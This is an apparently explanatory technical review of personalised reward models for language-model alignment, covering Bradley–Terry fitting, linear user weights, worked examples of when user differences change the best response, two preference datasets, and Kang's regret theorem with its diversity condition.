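# Which reward components change the best response in personalised language-model alignment

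## How a personalised reward is built and what counts as the best response

Personalised alignment adjusts a large language model to the tastes of its individual users. Most work on it uses a reward model, a function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people like better. Developers use that number to train the language model further or to choose the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. A personalised reward model scores responses separately for each user, whereas a conventional one gives the same scores for everybody.

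### From choices to scores

A personalised reward is usually built from records of people's choices. Each record holds a prompt, the response that someone picked and one they did not pick. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain that choices are used because asking people to write ideal answers is slow and expensive, and most people are better at picking the better of two answers than at writing a good one.

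To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to pick either. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the person picks it with a probability of 73%, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that the person picks the first response. Fitting adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)))) over all records, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. A pair that the function already puts in the right order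 with a wide gap adds almost nothing to this sum. A pair in the wrong order adds roughly the size of its gap, or more, so the largest errors have the most influence on the fit.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the choice probabilities or the top-ranked response (Kang, 2026, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*).

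### What a single reward does with disagreement

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give a small example of how one reward can misrepresent two users. User A prefers a formal response to a casual one, and user B prefers the casual one. Suppose each picks their favourite 98% of the time, and a developer fits one reward to the pooled choices. The pool contains as many votes for formal as for casual, so the fitted reward gap is about zero, even though both users have strong preferences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes fitting one Bradley–Terry model to such data as treating differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

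With a third response, short and neutral in tone, A's rewards might be 2 for formal, 1 for short and −2 for casual, and B's −2, 1 and 2. If the pool has equal numbers of A's and B's, the short response beats each of the others in 61% of choices and gets the highest fitted reward, even though it is neither group's favourite. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain the general pattern in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats alignment as a voting problem. With unlimited data and no constraints on the score of each response, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that divide people.

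The short response is a reasonable choice if everyone has to get the same one, because its average reward is 1 and the average for either of the others is 0. The fit does not always pick the response with the highest average, but here it does. A system that could distinguish A from B would gain one more unit of reward per user.

The single reward can also misdescribe the pool. With seven A's for every three B's, the pooled log-odds are 0.10 for formal over short and 0.81 for formal over casual, so a single Bradley–Terry reward would have to score short 0.71 above casual. The actual log-odds of short over casual are 1.09, so no three scores fit all three numbers. More generally, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for some mixtures of Bradley–Terry users, no single Bradley–Terry reward fits the pooled preferences.

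### A reward for each user

The personalised form that most of this literature uses is linear:

R_u(x,y) = λ_u · φ(x,y).

Here φ(x,y), the shared representation, is a list of numbers that describes response y to prompt x and is the same for all users. The user weights λ_u are a list of the same length that records how much user u values each entry. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Each entry, or more generally each direction in the representation, is a reward component.

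The running example needs two components. The first, formality, is 1 for the formal response, −1 for the casual one and 0 for the short one. The second, concision, is 1 for the short response and 0 for the other two. Weights of (2, 1) reproduce A's rewards exactly, and weights of (−2, 1) reproduce B's. The two users value concision equally but have opposite preferences about formality.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the reward components from data, and a fitted component need not match a named quality such as formality. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, treats both the representation and the weights as unknown and estimates them together from the choices. Papers also differ in which weights they allow. Lee and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so B's dislike of formality would need a separate component that rewards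 casual writing. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow both positive and negative weights, as in the example here.

The linear form is attractive because it leaves little to estimate for each user. With ten components, a new user adds ten unknown numbers instead of a whole reward model, and all users' choices help estimate the representation. Low-rank methods build on this by keeping the number of components small.

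Substituting the personalised reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that user u prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(λ_u · (φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂))). If both responses have the same value on a component, that component cancels out. Comparisons between equally formal answers therefore give no information about how much the user cares about formality. Kang extends the model to more than two responses by making the probability of picking a response proportional to the exponential of its reward, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two.

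### Best response, margin and regret

For a prompt x, the best response for user u is the response y with the highest R_u(x,y) among those the reference policy π0 can produce. The reference policy is the model before preference alignment, typically after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and π0(y|x) is the probability that it produces y in response to x. Because π0 limits the candidates, the best response may fall well short of what the user would ideally like.

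The margin is the difference in reward between the best and second-best candidates. It is 1 for both A and B, since each has a favourite at 2 and the short response at 1. Kang's theory assumes that the margin exceeds some fixed positive number for every user and practically every prompt. This is hard to satisfy in language because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, sampled responses tend to include many near-copies of one answer, and a light paraphrase of the best response has almost the same reward as the original. The assumption is reasonable only if one first groups answers that users cannot tell apart, and Kang defends it in roughly those terms.

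Regret is the true reward of the best response for user u minus the true reward of the response the learner picks. The learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward for that user. If it gives both users the short response, each has a regret of 1. If it gives B the formal response, B's regret is 4. Regret is zero whenever the learner picks the best response, even if its estimates for the other responses are far from their true rewards. When it picks a different response, the regret is at least the margin. Researchers usually average regret over prompts and users.

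### The policy that users meet

Most deployed systems do not simply return the top response. Developers train the model to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy, by maximising the average reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π0, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The exact solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(ηR(x,y)).

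The new policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. η sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities. Suppose the reference policy produces the formal response 20% of the time, the short one 50% and the casual one 30%. User A would then receive the following mix.

| Tilt strength η | Formal (reward 2) | Short (reward 1) | Casual (reward −2) |
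|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| 1 | 51% | 47% | 1% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |

At η = 0.5, A's best response is not the most common one, because the reference policy started with so many short answers. At η = 1, the average reward is about 0.53 lower than if A always got the formal response. The table uses A's true rewards, so these shortfalls come from keeping the policy close to π0, not from ignorance of A's tastes.

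A learner can therefore be judged by its top response alone or by its whole distribution, and the two results can differ. Kang's earlier paper on greedy methods shows that a fitted reward can identify the best response while the sampled policy built on it is still inaccurate. Regret as defined above considers only the top response. It suits systems that generate several candidates and return the highest-scoring one, but is less informative about a chatbot that samples a single answer.

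### Two datasets of disagreeing users

Two public datasets recur in the experiments, because both record who made each choice.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Of the 1,500 people who filled in the opening survey, 1,396 went on to talk to language models, using prompts they wrote themselves. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on anything, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two responses to rate at each turn. Researchers who need pairs take the higher-rated response as the preferred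 one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset. Paid annotators in five countries picked one of four responses at each turn. The researchers set some of the prompts, and the annotators wrote the others.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin | born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
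| Comparisons in total | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

(The figure of 15,000 participants that Eldagla and colleagues attach to Community Alignment belongs to a separate survey that Zhang and colleagues ran for the same paper.)

The last row of the table matters most here. In PRISM, almost every prompt was used by only one person, so differences between people's ratings reflect both their tastes and what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of near-identical prompts, including one on whether God exists with seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and people's ratings still diverged within these clusters. They also estimated that the most popular model in the US sample would be the first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three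 others drawn at random. Some of this variation must come from individuals rating inconsistently, because slider ratings are noisy. Community Alignment makes differences in taste easier to isolate because many people judged the same responses to the same prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how the candidate responses are generated. When they sampled four ordinary responses to an everyday prompt, in 60–80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none put security first. People who would have preferred such a response had no way to show it. For the opening turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, they instead had a model write three deliberately different responses together and added one default response.

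### How much of the difference must a system learn?

Consider a third user, C, with weights of (3, 1). C's rewards are 3 for formal, 1 for short and −3 for casual. C cares more about formality than A does, and with enough comparisons a developer could measure the difference. Yet the formal response is best for both, and a system that served C with A's weights would always pick the right answer. Confusing A with B, by contrast, costs 4 units of reward each time. (Under the sampled policy even the gap between A and C has some effect. At η = 1, C should get the formal response 75% of the time and would get it 51% of the time with A's weights.)

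Two users can have different rewards but the same best response, so it is an open question how much of the difference between users a system has to learn. The answer depends on which differences in weights can change the top-ranked candidate and how often real users differ in those ways. Published results on whether personalised rewards help are in conflict. Kang calls the empirical case "mixed", and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and Eldagla and colleagues reach opposite conclusions from experiments that both include PRISM. Such experiments commonly measure held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen response pairs for which the reward model picks the response the user preferred. This measure counts every pair equally, including pairs in which neither response is the user's best.

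## One prompt, four answers: when a difference between users matters

One prompt and a few candidate answers are enough to work out by hand which differences between users matter. This example uses the prompt "Why are there two high tides a day?" and assumes that the reference policy can produce four answers to it. The letters A to D now stand for these answers, and the users are U1 to U4. Three components describe each answer: accuracy, detail, and interest in the topic, meaning how much the answer offers someone who enjoys astronomy. The numbers are invented.

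| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, fairly full | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: accurate, brief | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C: less accurate, fairly brief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: less accurate, very detailed | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Each user has a weight for each component, listed in the same order as the components. For example, U1's reward for A is 1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.14.

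| User | Weights | A | B | C | D | Best | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | (1, 0.3, 2) | 2.14 | 1.96 | 1.65 | 2.04 | A | 0.10 |
| U2 | (3, 0.1, −1) | 2.28 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.18 | A | 0.06 |
| U3 | (1, −0.1, 2) | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.45 | 1.32 | B | 0.06 |
| U4 | (1, 0.6, 2) | 2.38 | 2.02 | 1.80 | 2.58 | D | 0.20 |

The distance between two users' weights is a poor guide to whether they need different answers. U1 and U2 are 3.61 apart and disagree about whether interest is good, yet A is best for both. U3 and U4 are only 0.4 and 0.3 from U1, but U3 should get B and U4 should get D. A developer who grouped users by similar weights would put U1, U3 and U4 together and leave U2 out. Any single answer for that group would be wrong for at least two of its members.

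### Only differences between answers count

U1 prefers A to D because A's reward is higher, and the gap between the two rewards is

λ · (φ(A) − φ(D)) = 0.4 × (accuracy weight) − 1.0 × (detail weight).

All four answers to this prompt have the same value for interest, so the interest weight cancels when any two are compared. Interest adds 1.0 to each of U1's rewards and subtracts 0.5 from each of U2's, so neither ranking changes. Most of the distance between U1 and U2 comes from this weight.

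Kang first removes such constants by centring the representation, subtracting from each component its average over the reference policy's responses to that prompt. If the four answers are equally likely, the averages are 0.7 for accuracy, 0.825 for detail and 0.5 for interest. Answer A becomes (0.2, −0.025, 0) and D becomes (−0.2, 0.975, 0), and the interest entry is zero for all four. Kang proves in a lemma that centring doesn't change the choice probabilities, the best response or the sampled policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove the equivalent result for any two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt. Their paper introduced a way to train a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model.

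Some differences in users' weights can cancel even when no component is constant across the answers. If accuracy rose in fixed proportion to detail, a user could shift weight from one to the other without changing any comparison. In general, a change in weights leaves every comparison on a prompt unchanged if it is perpendicular to every difference φ(y) − φ(y′) between candidate answers. Four answers have at most three independent differences, so with ten components, a user's weights could change in at least seven independent directions without affecting the comparisons on that prompt.

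### Scale, and what choices can reveal

Multiplying all of a user's weights by the same positive number multiplies every reward by that number, so the order of the answers stays the same. U2's weights could be (3, 0.1, −1) or (300, 10, −100), and A would be best either way.

Together, these two rules reduce each user to a single number on this prompt, the ratio of the detail weight to the accuracy weight. The interest weight drops out, and the accuracy weight is positive for all four users. The ratio is 0.3 for U1, 0.03 for U2, −0.1 for U3 and 0.6 for U4. U1 is now closer to U2 than to U3 or U4. But even this distance doesn't determine which users need the same answer, because U2 and U3 are the closest pair, 0.13 apart, and they need different answers.

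*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to analyse such cancellations. Many rewards can fit the same data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. This ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit lead to the same result in the intended use. To test this, one can list the changes to a reward that leave the data the same and check that each also leaves the result the same. The paper's theorems concern agents that take many actions in sequence. For a language model that gives one response to a prompt, the main cases are as follows.

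| What is computed from the reward | Add a constant to every answer | Multiply by a positive number | Reorder the answers below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | same | same | same |
| Full ranking of the answers | same | same | changes |
| Bradley–Terry choice probabilities | same | changes | changes |
| Sampled policy at a fixed η | same | changes | changes |

Finding the best response tolerates the most ambiguity about the reward, so a learner can be wrong about a great deal and still find it. A full ranking of the responses is more than enough information. Skalse and colleagues point out that a ranking is not always enough for an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes, because its choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another. A system that only picks a response from a list does not have to weigh uncertain outcomes in this way.

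Noisy choices reveal more about the reward than perfectly consistent ones. If U1 always picked the answer with the higher reward, nobody could tell U1 from a user with weights ten times as large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, U1 picks A over D 52% of the time, and the other user does so 73% of the time. With enough repetitions, a developer could measure the scale of the weights from these frequencies, though knowing it wouldn't help choose the best response. Skalse and colleagues caution that this measurement depends heavily on people making errors in exactly the way the model assumes.

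### Cones of weights

Answer A is best for a user when it scores higher than each alternative. Each comparison gives a condition on the user's weights, where a is the weight on accuracy and d is the weight on detail.

- A beats B when 0.6d > 0.
- A beats C when 0.4a + 0.3d > 0.
- A beats D when 0.4a − d > 0.

For a user who values accuracy, the first and third conditions determine when A is best. They depend on the ratio of detail weight to accuracy weight, d/a. A is best when this ratio is between 0 and 0.4, B when it is negative, and D when it is above 0.4.

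In the three-dimensional space of weights, each condition holds on one side of a plane through the origin, perpendicular to the difference between the two answers. The weights that satisfy all the conditions form a cone, because any positive multiple of a point in the region is also in it. Here the cones are wedges that extend without limit in both directions along the interest axis, so U1 and U2 can be far apart and still share a region.

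In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) state the same fact for agents that act over many steps, and credit it to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Brown and colleagues wanted a short test of whether a robot's values match a person's. Under their criterion, the robot passes if everything it might consider optimal is also optimal for the person, even if their rewards differ. By that standard, a system that used U1's weights to serve U2 would pass on the tides prompt.

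They also identify a problem at the edges of the cones. A reward of zero for everything makes every answer at least as good as the alternatives, so it belongs to every answer's cone, but an agent with that reward might do anything. On the boundary between two cones, two answers tie, and the learner's choice depends on how it breaks ties. The weights must therefore make the right answer strictly better than every alternative.

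A user's distance from the boundary where the best answer and an alternative tie is the reward gap between the two answers divided by the length of the difference between their representations. U1 prefers A to D by 0.10, and the difference between A and D has length 1.08, so a change of about 0.09 in U1's weights can be enough to make D best, if it puts more weight on detail and less on accuracy. Even a very large change in U1's interest weight would not affect which answer is best.

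Errors in the shared representation can have the same effect. If the learner recorded D's interest value as 0.56 instead of 0.5, its estimate of U1's reward for D would rise from 2.04 to 2.16, and it would wrongly pick D over A. The same error would not change its choice for the other three users. Only representation errors large enough to change someone's best response count in Kang's theorem on when a population of users teaches a system enough.

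The geometry also shows that a system may need to ask only a few questions. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a procedure for finding one person's weights through a series of comparisons. Each choice rules out the weights on one side of a plane, leaving a region of all the weights that fit the person's choices. For a user who values accuracy and chooses consistently, two questions are enough on the tides prompt. The system first asks the user to choose between A and B. If the user picks B, B is best and the system can stop. If the user picks A, the system asks about A and D, and the winner is best. The remaining region is still infinitely large, but all the weights in it give the same best response.

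Real choices are noisier. U1 would choose A over D only 52% of the time, so the question would have to be repeated about 1,600 times for the difference from an even split to reach two standard errors. A mistake here would do little harm, since giving U1 answer D instead of A lowers the reward by only 0.10.

### How many answers a population needs

Answer C is never the best response for a user who values accuracy. The average of A and B scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.5 on both detail and interest, so it matches C on detail and interest and beats it on accuracy. For any such user, the average reward of A and B is therefore higher than C's reward, which means at least one of them must beat C. A, B and D are therefore enough to give every such user their best response, however many users there are.

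C has a cone of its own among people with unusual tastes. It would be best for someone who wants a short, inaccurate answer, with weights of −1 on accuracy and −0.5 on detail. Some answers are never the sole best choice for any user. Suppose the reference policy could also produce E = (0.7, 1.2, 0.5), a compromise between A and D. E lies inside the convex hull of the other answers, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For every user, E's reward is therefore a weighted average of the other answers' rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

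Researchers who study decisions with several objectives call a collection like A, B and D a convex coverage set. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines it as a set that contains, for every permitted choice of weights, at least one option with the highest weighted sum. It requires the weights to be positive and add up to one. If no user can have a negative weight on detail, A is always at least as good as B, so two answers are enough. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a coverage set contains a best option for each person even when their weights differ, and suggests it as a starting point when a group has to agree on one option.

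The argument depends on rewards being weighted sums. A user who wants the most accurate answer among those with a detail of at least 1 should get E, but no set of weights on the three components can make E the sole winner. The 2014 survey gives a similar case, in which a mine owner prefers a site with some of each of two minerals but a weighted sum would always pick a site with only one of them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* gives the standard reply, taken from Ng and Russell, which is to put the nonlinearity into the components. If a fourth component is 1 when detail is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, a large weight on it rules out every answer except D and E, and E then wins because it is more accurate. So whether an answer is redundant depends on which components the developer has included.

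Giving every user their best policy can require many policies when there are many prompts. Each prompt has its own thresholds where the best response changes, and a user's best policy must choose that user's best response to every prompt. If a thousand prompts each had two different thresholds for the ratio of detail to accuracy, there could be 2,001 different best policies. When the policies are ordered by that ratio, though, neighbours would differ on only one prompt, so a few of them might serve everyone nearly as well as the full set.

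*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on language models. Its algorithm, PALM, looks for a small portfolio of policies that includes, for any non-negative weights on a fixed list of reward functions, one that scores close to the best achievable. It lays a grid over the possible weights and optimises a policy for one grid point at a time, skipping points where an existing policy already scores well enough. It then removes policies that have become redundant.

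To decide whether it can skip a point, the algorithm needs an upper limit on the best score there without computing the best policy. The best score is a convex function of the weights, so between two points where it is known, it cannot rise above the straight line that joins them. In the tides example, with an accuracy weight of 1 and an interest weight of 0, the best score is 0.90 at a detail weight of 0 and 1.22 at 0.4. At 0.2, halfway between, it can be at most 1.06. Answer A scores exactly 1.06 there, so the algorithm doesn't need to check the other answers.

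The table gives results for the largest portfolio on each task. The last column is the biggest shortfall, as a share of the best score, among weights Kim and colleagues held out for testing.

| Task | Reward functions | Grid points | Policies optimised | Policies kept | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% |
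| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% |

On Safety Alignment, a single policy fell short by 17% on average and 44% at worst. Adding a second policy cut these figures to 0.2% and 5%, so some personalisation clearly helped, but two policies captured nearly all of the benefit. These results come from reward functions and weights drawn at random, not from real users, whose weights might cluster near a threshold or all fall on one side of it. The percentages for Safety Alignment and Helpful Assistants also depend on how the researchers rescaled the rewards, because adding a constant to every score changes the percentage shortfall without changing anyone's preferences.

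Kim and colleagues give another example in which the distance between weights is a poor guide to how much the answers differ, as it is for U1, U2 and U3. They asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, and varied the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The weights (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 apart, but they produced almost identical answers saying that it is not wrong. Weights of about (0.7, 0.3), only 0.29 from the even split, produced an answer saying that people generally consider it wrong. The researchers chose this one prompt as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

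### The same users on another prompt

The four users now ask for a book to read on a long train journey. The reference policy can suggest a popular book on astronomy, F = (0.8, 0.5, 0.9), or a detective novel, G = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). The two suggestions have the same accuracy and detail scores, so each user's preference depends only on their weight for interest, which had no effect on the tides prompt. U1, U3 and U4 all prefer F by 1.6, despite the differences that separated them on that prompt, and U2 prefers G by 0.8.

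Whether a component is relevant therefore depends on the prompts. It is relevant to a set of prompts if it can change the best response to at least one of them. A developer who had seen these users choose only among answers about tides would know nothing about their interest weights. A fitted weight of 2 would match the data as well as one of −2, so the developer would have no basis for recommending a book. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for agents that learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. Ambiguity that was harmless in the first environment can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the second behaves differently. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after each action, so it does not apply directly to single responses, but the book example has the same problem in a simpler form.

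Whether a difference between users matters depends on the candidate responses as much as on the prompt. If the reference policy could produce only A and C in reply to the question about tides, A would be best for all four users, so there would be nothing to personalise. We would also learn little about the users from their choices, because a comparison of A with C depends only on the combination 0.4a + 0.3d. U1 would pick A 62% of the time and U3 59%, even though their best answers differ when B is available.

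Zhang and colleagues documented that ordinary responses are similar to one another, which causes this problem in practice. They report that many popular alignment methods, from prompting to reinforcement learning, struggled to learn differing preferences from existing datasets. When a study finds that personalised rewards add little, the reason may therefore be that the model's responses were too similar, not that its users agreed.

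### When the system samples its answer

Everything so far assumes that the system returns the top-scoring response. A policy may instead sample each response in proportion to π0(y|x) exp(ηR(x,y)). If the reference policy produces the four tides answers equally often and η = 1, the users receive these mixes (rounded, so rows may not add up to 100%).

| User | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 30% | 25% | 18% | 27% |
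| U2 | 39% | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| U3 | 30% | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| U4 | 29% | 20% | 16% | 35% |

The order of similarity to U1 is now reversed. Turning U1's mix of answers into U2's would mean moving 21 percentage points from some answers to others, compared with 9 for U3's and 8 for U4's. U2 is the only one of the three who shares U1's best response, but U2's mix is the least like U1's, mainly because U2's accuracy weight is three times U1's, which makes the less accurate answers much rarer.

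The scale of the weights matters here because multiplying them by ten has the same effect as multiplying η by ten. U4 gets D 35% of the time with the weights in the table and would get it 88% of the time with weights ten times as large. As η grows, each user's mix concentrates on their best response. At η = 50, U1 and U2 get A, and U3 gets B, more than 95% of the time, so the pattern from the first part of the example returns.

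Rafailov and colleagues show that the formula for the sampled policy can be inverted to recover the reward of every response, up to a constant for each prompt, from the policy, the reference policy and η. So two users have the same ideal sampled policy only if their rewards differ by such a constant. Any other difference, including one between two answers that neither user likes, changes how often the responses should appear. The interest weight still has no effect on the tides prompt, since it contributes only a constant there. But a system that samples has to learn every component that varies across the answers, as well as the size of the weights.

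The sampled policy does change more smoothly. When a user's ratio of detail weight to accuracy weight passes 0.4, the best response jumps from A to D, while the sampled mix hardly changes. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, see such jumps as a drawback of weighted sums when one model has to serve every choice of weights. They replace the weighted sum with a nonlinear score that penalises large shortfalls on individual objectives, and prove that the best achievable combination of objectives is then unique and changes continuously with the weights. Their experiments use simulated control tasks, not language. Near the threshold, the jump has little effect on reward. A user with an accuracy weight of 1 and a detail weight of 0.41 loses only 0.01 by getting A instead of D.

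Kang judges learners by their top response for a related reason. Under that criterion, a good learner can eventually stop making mistakes that add regret, whereas the total regret of a sampled policy can keep growing. Kang attributes the remaining regret to random sampling rather than to anything the learner has yet to learn about its users.

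## Kang's theorem: user diversity and bounded regret

In May 2026, Kang published the main theoretical result on how much a personalised system must learn about its users. Under the theorem's conditions, the system's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, because after some point it stops picking wrong responses. One condition is that users' weights vary enough for their choices to reveal any representation error that would change someone's best response.

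### The model and its two assumptions

The users form a fixed, finite group. In each round, one user and one prompt arrive at random, independently of each other, and user u arrives with probability ρ(u). The system shows the user K responses, and the user's choice follows the extension of the Bradley–Terry model described earlier.

A candidate is a guess that specifies one representation and a list of weights for each user. The learner searches a class of candidates that contains the true one. It cannot identify the true candidate, because doubling every entry of the representation and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged. Kang only requires the learner to find a candidate that gives the correct best responses.

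The first assumption, C1, is that the class is compact and continuous. Roughly, the parameters of the representation and the weights range over a closed and bounded set, and a small change in them makes only a small change in any reward. In the earlier paper on greedy methods, Kang shows that C1 holds for ordinary linear rewards with bounded weights and features, and for neural networks with bounded parameters and continuous activations. The proof needs two consequences of C1. All rewards lie between −B and B for some number B, and for any tolerance, there is a finite set of candidates such that every candidate in the class is within that tolerance of at least one of them.

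C2 is the earlier assumption that every user's margin is at least some positive number Δ on practically every prompt. It must hold for every candidate in the class, which is a much stronger requirement than holding for the true one alone. This rules out any candidate in which some user's weights are all zero, because every response would tie for that user, and any candidate with very weak preferences.

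It also breaks the class into separate pieces. On the tides prompt, A and D tie when the ratio of detail weight to accuracy weight is 0.4, so the class must leave out a range of ratios around that value. It must do the same around the threshold on every other prompt. With thousands of prompts whose thresholds differ, these gaps could cover most possible weights. Developers normally let the weights vary continuously, so C2 does not describe the models they fit. Kang acknowledges this about a simulation in the earlier paper, where the fitted class includes a reward of zero for everything.

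### The greedy learner

The learner in the theorem repeats five steps.

1. A user and a prompt arrive.
2. The learner samples K responses from its current policy for that user, which in the first round is π0.
3. The user picks one, and the learner adds the choice to its records.
4. The learner refits the representation and all users' weights, choosing the candidate that makes the whole record most probable.
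5. It updates each user's policy to π0 exp(ηR), rescaled, where R is the fitted reward.

The last step always starts from the original reference policy, not the previous round's policy. "Greedy" means that the learner acts on its current estimates as they stand, though it may still show a response other than the top-scoring one.

Greedy learning is risky in many problems because a learner that underestimates a good response may stop showing it and never correct the estimate. The usual remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to a response's estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. Calculating the bonus takes a lot of compute for large models.

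Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that the bonus is unnecessary when the learner has to stay close to a reference policy. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's choices.) With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy in step 5 gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under π0. At η = 1, that is between 37% and 272%. No response disappears, so the learner keeps getting the information that would correct a mistake, but the bound on regret has an extra factor of e^η. In simulations with six responses, Wu and colleagues found that greedy and optimistic learners improved at about the same rate, though the greedy learner had slightly more total regret.

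Kang's learner samples in this way, but its regret depends only on its top response for each user. A user can therefore see mediocre samples even in rounds with zero regret.

### Building the diversity condition

Suppose p is the true candidate and q is a mistaken one. The condition applies to q only if its weights are within a small distance r of those in p for every user, and giving everyone the best response according to q would produce regret of at least ε₀, averaged over users and prompts. Since the weights are nearly right, the errors that cause this regret must come from the representation.

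Let g(x,y) be the representation in q minus the representation in p, both centred. If the learner used q's representation with the true weights, its estimate of user u's reward would be off by λ_u · g(x,y). Squaring this error and averaging over users gives

Σ_u ρ(u) (λ_u · g)² = gᵀGg, where G = Σ_u ρ(u) λ_u λ_uᵀ.

G is the second-moment matrix of the user weights. Its diagonal entries are the average squared weights on each component, and the other entries are the average products of two weights. Averaging gᵀGg over prompts, and over responses from the reference policy, gives a single number for each mistaken candidate. Kang's diversity modulus is the lowest such number:

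d(r) = inf E[gᵀGg],

where the infimum runs over every candidate that could be the truth and every mistaken candidate with the two properties above. The population has decision-relevant diversity if d(r) stays above zero as r shrinks to zero, with ε₀ set to the smallest positive regret possible in the class. Shrinking r leaves fewer mistaken candidates to consider, so the modulus can only rise. The condition therefore holds as soon as d(r) is positive for any one value of r.

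The modulus measures how much users' rewards change under the representation error that is hardest to notice among those that still make users worse off.

In the tides example, suppose the four users are equally common, the four answers are equally likely, and this is the only prompt. Candidate q has the right weights but records D's interest as 0.56 instead of 0.5, the error described earlier. Only U1 then gets the wrong answer, with a regret of 0.10, so the average regret over the four users is 0.025. After centring, the interest entry of g is 0.045 for D and −0.015 for the other answers, and its other entries are zero. The average squared interest weight is 3.25, so E[gᵀGg] is 0.0022.

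An error in detail must be much larger to have the same effect, because U1 cares less about detail. If q records D's detail as 2.2 instead of 1.8, D again overtakes A for U1 by 0.02. That error is nearly seven times as large, but E[gᵀGg] is only 0.0035. The modulus measures errors by their effect on rewards, so a large error in something people care little about can count about as much as a small error in something they care about a lot.

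An error that affects no user's reward has a value of zero, but it can't change anyone's best response either. So once r is small enough, every candidate that causes regret has a value above zero. The condition also requires a single positive lower bound on all of these values.

### A simpler sufficient condition

The definition is hard to check directly because it involves every pair of candidates in the class, but Kang's Lemma 4.3 gives an easier test. The diversity condition holds if G has full rank for every candidate, meaning that for any direction in the representation, some user has a non-zero weight along it. The smallest eigenvalue of G is then positive, and gᵀGg is at least that eigenvalue times the squared length of g. Only small representation errors can therefore be hard to notice, and small enough errors do not change any best response. Kang compares this to task diversity in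 transfer learning, where the training tasks must cover every direction that later tasks will use.

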